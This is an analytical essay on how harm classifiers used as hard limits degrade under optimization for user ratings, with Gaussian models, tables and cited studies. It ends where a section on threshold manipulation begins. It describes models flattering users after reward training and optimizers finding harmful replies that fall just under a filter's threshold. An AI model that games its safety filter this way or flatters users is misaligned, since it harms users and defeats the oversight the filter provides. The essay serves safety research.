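# Goodhart effects when a harm score is used as a limit instead of an objective

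## What a harm score is and what it means to use it as a limit

A harm score is a number that estimates how much harm an AI system's output would cause. It usually comes from a classifier, a model trained on examples that people labeled harmful or harmless. Developers often use the score as a limit. They set a threshold, forbid outputs that score above it, and optimize for some other reward, such as good user ratings, among the outputs that remain.

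But the score is only an estimate, and Goodhart's law holds that a statistical measure tends to lose its relation to what it measures once people use it for control. The law is usually stated for a measure that becomes a target. A limit isn't quite a target, since nothing pushes the score further down once it is low enough, and it is not obvious that the law applies as strongly to limits.

### The running example

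A hypothetical assistant advises people about work, money, health and quarrels at home, and its developer wants high user ratings. For each message, the assistant drafts several replies, and a classifier gives each draft a harm score between 0 and 1. The developer's software discards drafts that score above 0.5 and sends the user the remaining draft with the highest predicted rating.

The reward half of this example has a real counterpart in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In an early assessment, the company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, but said that user feedback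 can favour more agreeable replies. Such replies are hard for a harm classifier to catch because users like them and the damage happens later, outside the text.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a working filter for Gemini models. For each of four categories of harm, the filter gives a response one score for the probability that the response is harmful and another for the severity of the harm, both from 0 to 1. The customer chooses the level at which the filter blocks a response, and a blocked response comes back empty.

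True harm is the harm a reply actually does, which the system cannot observe directly. The harm score is the classifier's estimate of true harm, and the limit is the highest score allowed (0.5 here; called a "constraint" in technical papers). An accepted output is one whose score is at or below the limit. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful output that is accepted. The reward is whatever the system maximizes, here the predicted rating, and is separate from the harm score. A limit is binding when it changes which draft the system chooses, which happens only when the highest-rated draft scores above the limit.

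Harm scores differ from true harm for mundane reasons. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API blocks content based on its probability of being unsafe and ignores severity. The documentation gives the example that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second more severe. A limit on that score could therefore block the milder sentence and allow the more severe one.

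In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report a failure in their own company's product, a guard that scores a reply token by token as the assistant writes it and flags it once the scores cross set thresholds. A version trained on conventional data had learned to judge the user's prompt and largely ignore the reply. Given one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of such pairs correctly. This happened because about 98% of the unsafe replies in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was usually enough to guess the label. The same version still reached an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 72.8 out of 100 on six standard benchmarks, which would not have revealed the problem. They repaired it with a second round of training on 106,043 replies built around its errors.

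### Two ways to count misses

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and the classifier blocks 80% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Blocked | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful replies that the limit accepts, 40 out of 200, or 20%. The miss share is the share of accepted replies that are harmful, 40 out of 9,350, or about 0.4%. People easily confuse the two. A developer comparing classifiers wants the false negative rate, while the miss share is the chance that a reply a user receives is harmful.

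The miss share also depends on how common harm is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 replies were harmful and the classifier had the same error rates as before, it would accept 400 harmful and 7,600 harmless replies. The false negative rate would still be 20%, but the miss share would be 5%, more than ten times its earlier value.

Published figures for moderation systems are mostly false negative rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks, each with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items, and found false negative rates from about 8% to 54%. Models with similar false negative rates can still differ widely in miss share, the fraction of accepted items that are harmful. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both missed just under 8% of harmful items, but Llama also flagged 85% of the benign ones, so it accepted very few harmless items. Calculated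 from Hu's rates, the miss share is about 34% for Llama and 9% for Gemma.

### Why a measured rate may not survive an optimizer

Once an optimizer chooses the outputs, neither the false negative rate nor the miss share measured on other outputs can be assumed to hold. Statistics textbooks treat the miss share as something that varies with the population, but they treat the false negative rate as a property of the test.

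The false negative rate is an average over many kinds of harm, and a classifier is rarely equally good at detecting all of them. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of supervision systems for language models, used 100 harmful examples in each of eleven categories. The moderator omni-moderation detected 95% of the harmful examples in its best categories and 38% in its worst, while the strongest system detected between 85% and 100% in every category. So if training for user ratings shifts the assistant's harmful replies from a category where the classifier is strong to one where it is weak, the overall false negative rate rises even though the classifier hasn't changed.

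The miss share can change even when the pool of replies stays fixed. If the optimizer keeps only the 100 replies with the highest predicted ratings from the 9,350 accepted replies in the table, the miss share among them depends on how the 40 misses are rated. If the misses are scattered evenly through the ratings, the top 100 will probably contain none of them, or perhaps one. If all 40 are warm, flattering endorsements of bad decisions, they could all be in the top 100, making 40% of those replies harmful. The classifier is the same in both cases, but its errors are related to the reward differently, and a test on ordinary outputs doesn't measure that relation.

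The risk that matters to the user is therefore the selected risk, the probability that the output the optimizer returns breaks the true limit. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured it for a procedure like the one in the running example, which samples candidates, filters them and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In a toy problem where one candidate in a hundred was unsafe but accepted, the selected risk rose from 0.023 with a single candidate to 0.9996 with 8,192. It stayed near the starting rate when the choice among accepted candidates was random. They designed the toy problem so that the reward model made much larger errors on the unsafe accepted candidates than on the safe ones, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The effect was smaller with real language-model outputs.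 Over 256 candidates, the risk rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and fell to 6.8% with another, with everything else unchanged. Stronger selection can therefore make a filter perform worse or better than it did in testing, depending on what the selection rewards.

### One score, three uses

Write $R(y)$ for the reward of an output $y$, $S(y)$ for its harm score and $L$ for the limit. A developer can put the same score to work in at least three ways:

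- as a limit: maximize $R(y)$ subject to $S(y) \le L$
- as a penalty: maximize $R(y) - \lambda S(y)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the price of harm
- as the only quantity optimized: minimize $S(y)$

Under a limit, the optimizer gains nothing by lowering a score from 0.4 to 0.1, and no user rating, however high, makes up for a score of 0.6. Under a penalty, every reduction in the score improves the objective, and a high enough rating can offset any score. In some problems, though, a well-chosen penalty weight selects the same outputs as a limit. Minimizing the score alone ignores user ratings. In the running example, that would probably produce an assistant that often refuses and uses whatever odd phrasing the classifier rates as safest.

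*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support chatbot whose training reward subtracts a fixed penalty whenever it takes an unsafe action with a high-risk user. As the penalty grows without bound, the probability of a safe action approaches one. But in practice the penalty is finite and training includes some random exploration, so, as the paper acknowledges, a small fraction of high-risk cases may still receive unsafe actions.

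OpenAI's sycophancy episode also looks more like a failure of weights than of a limit. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and it believes that the April changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so no fixed limit backed up that signal. Afterwards the company committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, relying on proxy measurements if necessary. This moves behaviour problems from the weighted sum to a limit, which applies to a whole model rather than a single reply.

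### Goodhart's law in four types

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four types, and each has a version for harm scores.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Some harmful replies pass the limit only because the classifier happened to score them too low, so underestimates are more common among accepted replies than among replies in general. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains more generally that an unbiased estimate becomes biased when an item is picked because its estimate was the best.

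In extremal Goodhart, selection favours cases where the relation between score and harm seen on ordinary cases no longer holds. For example, a harm classifier trained on short answers may score them accurately. Training a model for high ratings may then produce long romantic role-play, which hardly appeared among the classifier's labelled examples, so its scores for role-play may be unreliable.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that changes the proxy without improving the goal. For example, the developer might notice that bluntly worded answers tend to get high harm scores and instruct the assistant to write in clinical language. The scores would fall, but the advice would be as bad as before.

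Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure, such as a user who rewords a request until a dangerous reply scores under the limit. The adversary need not be a person. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich search space contains elements that act as adversarial strategies. A strong enough search for highly rated replies could therefore find the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the reply most similar to a forbidden one among those the classifier fails to catch.

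The types of Goodhart effect also tend to appear at different levels of selection pressure, which is how hard the system searches for a high score or reward. Demski and Garrabrant give the rough order, from least pressure to most, as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A limit that holds when the assistant compares four drafts has been tested only under very weak selection pressure.

### A threshold with nothing to maximize inside it

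Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model already selects by a threshold. A regulator cares about a goal $G(s)$ that it cannot use directly, so it permits a state $s$ only when a metric $M(s) \ge c$. The assistant's filter is the same rule if the sign of the harm score is reversed so that high values mean safe. In the simplest case, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, and when a state has a high metric, its goal value is predictably lower than the metric.

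The basic model has no second quantity that somebody maximizes among the permitted states, so all the selection pressure comes from the threshold. A harm limit often applies very little pressure. The one in the table accepts 93.5% of replies, and discarding so few can't by itself change the relation between score and harm much. Most of the selection is for high user ratings, which the threshold model leaves out. According to a footnote, multiple metrics and restrictions follow "similar dynamics", but it gives no analysis of that case.

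They name their closest case after Campbell's law, a relative of Goodhart's law from social science. In this case, an agent sees the regulator's metric, picks its own metric to exploit the error in the regulator's, and selects on that. User ratings are different because nobody designed them around the classifier's blind spots. Whether outputs in those blind spots get higher ratings anyway has to be tested, and the answer may differ between rewards, as it did between the two reward models that Wachi and colleagues compared.

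Later formal work has mostly refined the account of proxies that somebody optimizes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the goal and the proxy's error are independent, and finds that much depends on their tails, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. If both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect. The paper also constructs a case of overoptimization in which the error has a heavy tail.

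The question about limits came up earlier in research on fairness. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out that a developer who maximizes predictive accuracy under a fairness constraint assumes that a measure stays good when it becomes a constraint, which would be an exception to the law. They think fairness measures are especially poor candidates for this exception, and argue that enforcing a fairness measure can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Their argument is mainly moral and conceptual, and they don't compare a constraint with a penalty under equal pressure.

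There are decent intuitions both for and against the idea that using a harm score as a limit reduces Goodhart effects. A limit removes the incentive to drive the score ever lower and to find text that fools the classifier as thoroughly as possible. But a binding limit also removes the highly rated harmful replies that the classifier recognizes and leaves the ones it misses, often near the top of the ratings.

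The evidence has to show whether using a harm score as a limit reduces exploitation of the score or only changes its form. Exploitation is reduced if, for a comparable gain in reward and comparable selection pressure, the selected replies carry less risk than when the score is used as a penalty or as the sole objective. If only the form changes, the score misses harmful replies about as often, but through a different kind of error. A harmful reply passes a limit if the score underestimates its harm by just enough to put it under the threshold, whereas a search for the lowest score favours the largest underestimates.

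## Theory: choosing the highest-reward output among those a harm score accepts

The regressional effect needs neither unusual outputs nor an adversary. It can undermine a harm limit even when the score is right on average.

Decision theorists call the simplest form of this effect the optimizer's curse, a bias that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces to selection itself. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the idea to a limit. They consider a planner who wants the best outcome within a budget, for example when choosing among maintenance schedules. If the planner accepts every schedule whose estimated cost fits the budget, the accepted schedules will disproportionately be ones whose costs were underestimated, and some may actually exceed the budget.

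The budget test alone is enough to produce that bias. A harm limit has the same problem, and searching for high reward may make it worse.

### A model of harm, score and reward

Suppose that true harm $H$ varies across outputs as a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harm score is $M = H + E$, where the error $E$ is an independent standard normal variable. The reward $R$ is also standard normal, with correlation $\rho$ with harm, and is otherwise independent noise. An output is harmful if $H$ exceeds 1, as it does for 15.9% of outputs. The filter accepts an output if $M$ is at most 0, as it is for half of all outputs. The percentages given for this model are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from published results.

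The score is a reasonably good proxy for harm. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a proxy with noise-to-signal ratio $\varepsilon$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ with its goal. Here $\varepsilon = 1$, so the score's correlation with harm is 0.71.

Take the score by itself first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the expected true value behind a noisy proxy, and for this model it reduces to

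$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid M] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,M = \frac{M}{2}.$$

On average, half of any difference in score is a real difference in harm and half is error. Accepted outputs have an average score of −1.13 but an average harm of −0.56, so anyone who treated the raw score as the actual harm would think these outputs safer than they are. This is Kim and Jang's bias, and it is easy to correct by halving the score.

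The reward brings in a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid M, R] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid M] + \beta\,\bigl(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid M]\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, R \mid M)}{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid M)}.$$

The first term, $\mathbb{E}[H \mid M]$, is the expected harm given the score alone. The bracket measures how far the output's reward lies above the average for outputs with that score. The coefficient $\beta$ converts this difference into a change in expected harm, and is the slope of the line that best predicts harm from reward among outputs with the same score.

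We find $\beta$ by writing the reward as $R = \rho H + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise. Among outputs with the same score, harm has variance ½, so the covariance between harm and reward is $\rho/2$ and the variance of the reward is $1 - \rho^2/2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the reward gives $\beta = \rho/(2-\rho^2)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\beta$ is 2/7, or about 0.29, so an output whose reward is one unit above the average for its score is expected to have harm about 0.29 units above the average for that score.

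### Crowding at the limit

Selecting for reward acts in two steps, the first of which moves the chosen output's score towards the limit. Because the score tracks harm, a reward that rises with harm also rises with the score. Many of the highest-reward outputs then score above the limit and are discarded, and the highest-reward output left tends to score not far below it. In the model, accepted outputs score −1.13 on average, but the highest-reward output among 1,000 accepted ones scores about −0.7 on average.

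If an optimizer can adjust its output continuously and more reward always requires a higher harm score, it will return an output exactly at the limit. The miss share is 7.9% for outputs at the limit, compared with about 2.5% for all accepted outputs. Outputs at the limit are riskier simply because their harm scores are higher, and the optimizer has not yet exploited any errors in the score.

Training can also cause crowding. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that tuning a language model to avoid its safety filter often pushes its replies towards the filter's decision boundary, where both kinds of error are most common. They also prove that the boundary is the worst place for a reply under three assumptions: passing a reply becomes less valuable as its score rises, blocking it becomes more valuable, and the developer has set the threshold optimally. The developer is then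 indifferent between passing and blocking a reply at the threshold, and a reply with any other score is worth at least as much to the whole system.

The proposed remedy is to reward the model for replies whose scores lie far from the threshold on either side. Before this training, between 7% and 20% of the replies that four models gave to jailbreak prompts scored in the middle of the range, between 0.1 and 0.9. Afterwards the share was 3% or less, and a language-model judge found the filtered system's output less harmful for all four. Because the comparison was with the untuned models, it is stronger evidence that the remedy works than it is that ordinary tuning causes crowding.

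### Selecting the score's underestimates

The second step takes place among outputs with the same score. Suppose every candidate sits exactly at the limit, so that $M = 0$. Since $M = H + E$, each candidate's harm equals the amount by which the score underestimates it. If reward increases with harm in this group, picking the output with the highest reward means picking one whose harm the score greatly underestimates.

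At the limit, the reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The highest reward averages 1.44 among 10 candidates, 2.35 among 100 and 3.03 among 1,000. Multiplying these averages by $\beta$ gives an expected harm of 0.41, 0.67 and 0.87. Harm varies around these expected values with a standard deviation of 0.65, so the probability that it exceeds 1 is about 18%, 31% and 42%.

The table compares these figures with those for two other cases, one where all the candidates are accepted but may score anywhere below the limit, and one with no limit.

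| Output chosen (ρ = 0.5) | No limit | From accepted outputs | From outputs exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 15.9% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Highest reward of 10 | 40% | 7% | 18% |
| Highest reward of 100 | 62% | 15% | 31% |
| Highest reward of 1,000 | 76% | 24% | 42% |

*Probability that the chosen output is harmful. The last three rows set the winning reward at its average value; averaging over the luck of the draw changes no figure by more than about one percentage point.*

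The limit reduces the risk in every row, but by a smaller proportion as selection pressure grows. For an output chosen at random, the filter cuts the risk to less than a sixth of its level without a limit, but for the best of 1,000 it cuts it only to about a third. A developer who tested the filter on random outputs would expect a miss share of 2.5% and could get ten times that.

The risk keeps rising toward certainty as the number of candidates grows, but it rises slowly. At the limit, it reaches 50% at between 6,000 and 7,000 candidates. A better classifier lowers every value in the column but leaves the pattern of increase much the same. If the standard deviation of the score's error were half as large, the miss share at the limit would be 1.3% for a random output and about 7% for the best of 1,000, still roughly a fivefold increase.

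*Scaling Laws* points out that if noise of this kind is the only problem, as in regressional Goodhart, optimizing a proxy harder always improves the true goal, but by less than the proxy suggests. The same is true here if the optimizer minimizes the harm score itself. When the harm score is a limit, however, the optimizer raises the reward while the score stays the same, so more optimization steadily increases actual harm whenever $\beta$ is positive.

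### When reward still predicts harm

The effect of the second step depends on the sign of $\beta$, and so on whether reward still predicts harm once the score is known. With $\rho = 0$, reward doesn't predict harm, and the risk at the limit stays at 7.9% however many candidates there are. With $\rho = -0.5$, selection makes outputs safer, and the risk at the limit falls to about 1.6%, 0.5% and 0.2% for the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates.

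Among outputs with the same score, the correlation between reward and harm can differ from their overall correlation, because reward can also be related to the classifier's errors. Let $R = aH + bE$ plus independent noise, where $H$ is harm and $E$ is the classifier's error. The score is $H + E$, so among outputs with the same score, an output with one unit more harm must have one unit less error. The covariance between harm and reward among these outputs is $(a-b)/2$. Selection is dangerous when $a > b$, meaning that reward rises more with true harm than with the classifier's overestimates.

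The overall correlation between ratings and harm can be misleading. Suppose users of the advice assistant enjoy edgy replies, and the classifier gives edgy replies higher harm scores whether or not they do any damage. Then $a = b$. Ratings are correlated with harm across all replies, and the highest-rated replies have harm scores close to the limit, but the risk there stays at 7.9%.

Suppose that users like a warm tone, which is unrelated to harm, and that warmth lowers the classifier's score. Then $a = 0$ and $b$ is negative. With $b = -0.5$, the risk at any given score is the same as in the main example, although ratings and harm are uncorrelated overall. There is no crowding, since warm replies score low and the limit rarely binds. But as selection for warmth gets stronger, the filter accepts nearly everything that selection favours, and the miss share rises back towards 15.9%, the rate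 with no filter.

The model also assumes that the classifier's error is unrelated to harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, a greater positive covariance between them can lower the expected goal value for a given proxy value. In the main example, where reward depends on the score only through harm, such a covariance would change the size of $\beta$ but not its sign.

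User ratings could rise or fall with harm. If the harm is immediate and falls on the person giving the rating, as with an insult or a recipe that fails, ratings should fall as harm rises. If the harm comes later or falls on someone else, it won't lower the rating, and users may like the very thing that makes the reply harmful, as when a reply tells a user she is entirely right about her sister. Engagement, such as time spent or return visits, seems more worrying, because dependence on the assistant is one of the harms at issue, and it directly raises engagement. These are guesses about $a$ and $b$. A developer can check them by taking accepted replies from a narrow band of scores just under the limit, having people label their true harm, and seeing whether the higher-rated ones are more harmful.

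The best available test on language models comes from Wachi and colleagues, whose filter became less safe under selection with one reward model and safer with another, though only the ranking differed. This reversal fits the sign condition well. With 256 candidates, the filter let through no safe reply in 1.6% of cases for both reward models. An unsafe reply outranked the best safe one in another 11.7% of cases with the Beaver reward model and 5.3% with Skywork. The prompts came from jailbreak benchmarks and a classifier supplied the safety labels, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

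Wachi and colleagues don't explain why the two reward models rank unsafe replies so differently. One possible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate one to score harm. A reward model built to leave out harm probably won't give a lower score to a harmful reply that does what the user asked. If so, using a reward that measures only usefulness and a limit that handles harm has a drawback, because such a reward may be more likely to have a positive $\beta$ than one that already penalizes harm to some extent.

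### Why calibrating on random outputs doesn't help

A natural response is to label a random sample of accepted outputs and recalibrate the score, so that a score of 10% corresponds to a 10% chance of harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) supports this approach, giving conditions under which it is best to train a model for accurate probabilities first and then apply preferences through a threshold. For example, if a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 10% probability of harm.

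By that rule, a random output at the limit in the Gaussian model should pass, because its probability of harm is 7.9%. If an output at the limit was selected for having the highest reward of 100 candidates, its probability of harm is 31%, and the same rule should block it. The rule and the calibration are both sound, but the 7.9% figure is correct only for random outputs at the limit, and labelling more of those will only confirm it.

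*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) draws the same distinction in general terms, between calibration on average and calibration among the inputs a selection rule picks. In its toy example, a classifier is perfectly calibrated on one group of inputs and badly miscalibrated on another. The average error is small if the second group is rare. The paper uses selection to avoid inputs where the classifier is unreliable, but a reward optimizer could just as well steer towards them.

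In practice, a well-calibrated safety judge can still confidently pass harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested Jev, a judge that gives a probability of harm and delegates a response when it isn't confident enough to decide. On a benchmark with human labels, its calibration error was only 0.014, yet it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%. Two guard classifiers, set to delegate equally often, confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4% of the harmful responses. Raising Jev's confidence threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but increased the share of all responses it delegated from 19.4% to 63%. These miss rates were measured before any optimization against the judges.

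*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a guarantee about random inputs can imply very little about an optimizer's choice. The paper studies conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to add a safety margin to a model's predictions. The margin covers the error on a random new case with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The proof uses points in a unit square with coordinates $u$ and $v$. A point is truly acceptable if $u + v \le 1$, but the learned constraint checks only $v$. Its error is therefore $u$, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the margin covers this error with exactly the chosen probability.

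Every objective in the construction rewards a high $v$, so the optimizer always picks a point on the top edge of the accepted region. Some objectives are highest at the left corner of that edge, where the error is zero, and others at the right corner, where the error is largest and the true constraint fails. The selected risk is the share of objectives that are highest at the right corner, and it can be anything from 0 to 1. Raising the coverage from 90% to 99% doesn't change it. The example is artificial, but the gap also appears in simulations, where a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the returned decisions.

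When test data differ from calibration data, statisticians routinely reweight the calibration data to match. Here, that would mean reweighting the random sample to resemble the outputs that the optimizer picks. Thind and colleagues show that this fails when the returned decision lies exactly on the edge of the accepted region, given continuously distributed errors and a correction fixed in advance. Random samples land on that edge with probability zero, so there is nothing to reweight. Choosing the best of $N$ sampled replies is a milder case, because a reply is at most $N$ times as likely to be returned as it would be in a random draw. Reweighting is possible in principle, but with a large $N$ a handful of highly rated replies would carry nearly all the weight.

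The alternative is to calibrate on selected cases. Thind and colleagues calibrate on the decisions that the optimizer returns for a sample of objectives. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops prediction sets whose coverage holds for the selected cases. In a drug-discovery test that selected compounds with extreme predicted affinities, ordinary conformal prediction missed its target coverage and the new sets met it. For the advice assistant, this would mean labeling the replies it sends after choosing among the drafts, and repeating this whenever the reward or the number of drafts changes.

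### Including the reward in the harm estimate

In this model, there is also a complete cure. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a Bayesian estimate, which discounts a noisy measurement towards typical values, seems to make regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat. The estimate has to use everything that influences the choice, though, and here that includes the reward. With $\rho = 0.5$, the formula for expected harm simplifies to

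$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid M, R] = \frac{3M + 2R}{7}.$$

Suppose the developer replaces the fixed limit on $M$ with a limit on this estimate, set so that no accepted output has more than a 7.9% probability of harm. The highest acceptable score then falls by two thirds of a unit for each extra unit of reward. An output with an average reward may score up to 0.17, while one with a reward of 2.35, typical of the best of 100 at the old limit, may score no more than −1.39. The selected output's probability of harm can't exceed 7.9%, however many candidates the optimizer compares, because the estimate already uses both the reward and the harm score, the only numbers available to the optimizer.

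A fixed safety margin is cruder. Kim and Jang describe a rule of this kind, which adds a multiple of the estimated uncertainty to each estimated cost, but they object that the multiple doesn't correspond to any stated tolerance for exceeding the budget. In the Gaussian model, the limit would have to drop from 0 to about −1.2 to bring the best of 100 candidates at the limit back to 7.9%. The filter would then accept a fifth of all outputs instead of half, and the margin would have to grow if the optimizer compared more candidates.

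Another option is to restrain the selection so that it stays statistically close to a random draw from the accepted outputs. Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk of the selected output then stays within a fixed distance of the ordinary miss share, however many candidates there are. But this also limits any benefit from selection. With Skywork, the reward model that favoured safe replies, their restrained method returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-reward reply.

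The corrected estimate is harder to get right in practice than in the model. The developer has to learn the 2 in $3M + 2R$ from labelled outputs, and few outputs in a random sample have rewards as high as the one the optimizer will return. Among 1,000 labelled outputs at the limit, about one will have a reward as high as the typical best of 1,000. The correction therefore assumes that the straight line fitted to ordinary rewards also holds at extreme ones. Even when the correction works, it makes the filter stricter the more users like a reply, so it will block some replies that are popular for good reasons.

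## Theory: unfamiliar outputs and deliberate evasion

A straight line fitted to ordinary outputs can be badly wrong about unusual ones. In the Gaussian model, the classifier's errors had the same spread everywhere, so a random sample already contained the kinds of error that selection would later pick out. In the extremal effect, by contrast, optimization moves the system towards kinds of output for which nobody has checked the score.

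### Ordinary scores, extreme outputs

Suppose two features of a reply determine its harm. The first, $x_1$, is the harm in the advice itself, on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. The second, $x_2$, is how strongly the reply encourages the user to rely on the assistant instead of on friends or doctors. True harm is $x_1 + x_2^2$. The classifier learned from one-off questions, where $x_2$ ranged only from 0 to 0.2, and its score is $x_1$. The limit on the score is 0.5. Users enjoy being told that they can always come back, so the reward rises with $x_2$.

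This classifier looks excellent on its training data. The term it ignores never exceeds 0.04 there, and if both features are spread evenly over their ranges, the score's correlation with true harm is 0.999. But if the optimizer holds $x_1$ at the limit and raises $x_2$ from 0.1 to 2, true harm rises from 0.51 to 4.5 while the harm score stays at 0.5.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart as a problem of worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value. That description fits a score that is being maximized. When the score is used as a limit, it stays at a value that was common in training while some other feature of the output becomes extreme. A developer watching harm scores during training would see them settle at or below 0.5 and would probably take this as a good sign.

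The check suggested for the regressional effect, comparing higher- and lower-rated replies just under the limit, doesn't help much here. Within the training range, true harm rises by only 0.04 from the lowest $x_2$ to the highest, and disagreement among the labelers would probably hide that difference. Even with perfect labels, the best linear correction fitted to the training range would predict only 0.39 of extra harm at $x_2 = 2$, about a tenth of the true figure.

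Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal effect, which look different for a classifier with a threshold. In model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but the proxy simplifies it and is accurate only near the data. In the example above, which is of this form, the true boundary of acceptable replies is the curve $x_1 = 0.5 - x_2^2$, and the classifier's boundary is the straight line $x_1 = 0.5$. The two nearly coincide on the training data. By $x_2 = 0.71$ the curve has fallen to $x_1 = 0$, so beyond that point no reply is acceptable, however sound its advice, but the classifier still accepts every reply with $x_1$ up to 0.5. A richer model with very precise labels could in principle recover the curve from ordinary data.

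In a change of regime, the relation itself differs between regions. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. For the assistant, suppose harm equals $x_1$ as long as the user still talks to other people, and jumps by 3 once she relies on the assistant alone. Data from before the jump contains no trace of it. Regular checks during training would catch model insufficiency as a gradual rise in harm, but would show nothing wrong before a change of regime.

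Their formula for a change of regime puts the boundary at some value of the proxy itself. In that case a limit offers protection, because it doesn't push the optimizer toward extremely low scores, where the classifier may behave strangely. But a limit doesn't stop the optimizer from crossing a boundary that depends on a feature the score doesn't measure.

### Attributes that nobody scores

In the example, the reward favours $x_2$ directly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an omitted attribute can decline even when nothing rewards that decline. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and each has a minimum value.

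Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one weren't, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best choice sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, it sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

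A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. This happens, for example, when each attribute matters less to the person the more of it there is.

The model contains no harm score, but a perfect limit on an omitted attribute can be represented as a higher floor for that attribute. The optimizer then drives the attribute down to the limit and stops. But the second theorem applies even if just one attribute has a low floor. A harm score that perfectly covers nine out of ten omitted attributes still allows an arbitrarily large loss if the tenth can fall far enough.

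The theorem describes optimization carried through to the end. In the recommender example, the total rises at first and falls only later, and real training stops at some point. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which may not be true of usefulness and harmlessness. A developer should probably treat it as a reason to ask which harms the score omits and how bad each could get, not as a forecast.

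Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for people to update the proxy as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. For a harm classifier, this would mean relabeling often. If training could take $x_2$ no further than 0.3 before the next round of relabeling, the unscored harm would be 0.09 instead of 4.

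### Manipulation that stops at the threshold

Unlike the cases so far, Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law includes an agent that tries to fool the classifier. The regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, its goal plus an error, and the agent selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by that error. For a harm limit, $G_R$ is safety, $X$ is the amount by which the score underestimates harm, and $G_A$ is whatever the agent wants.

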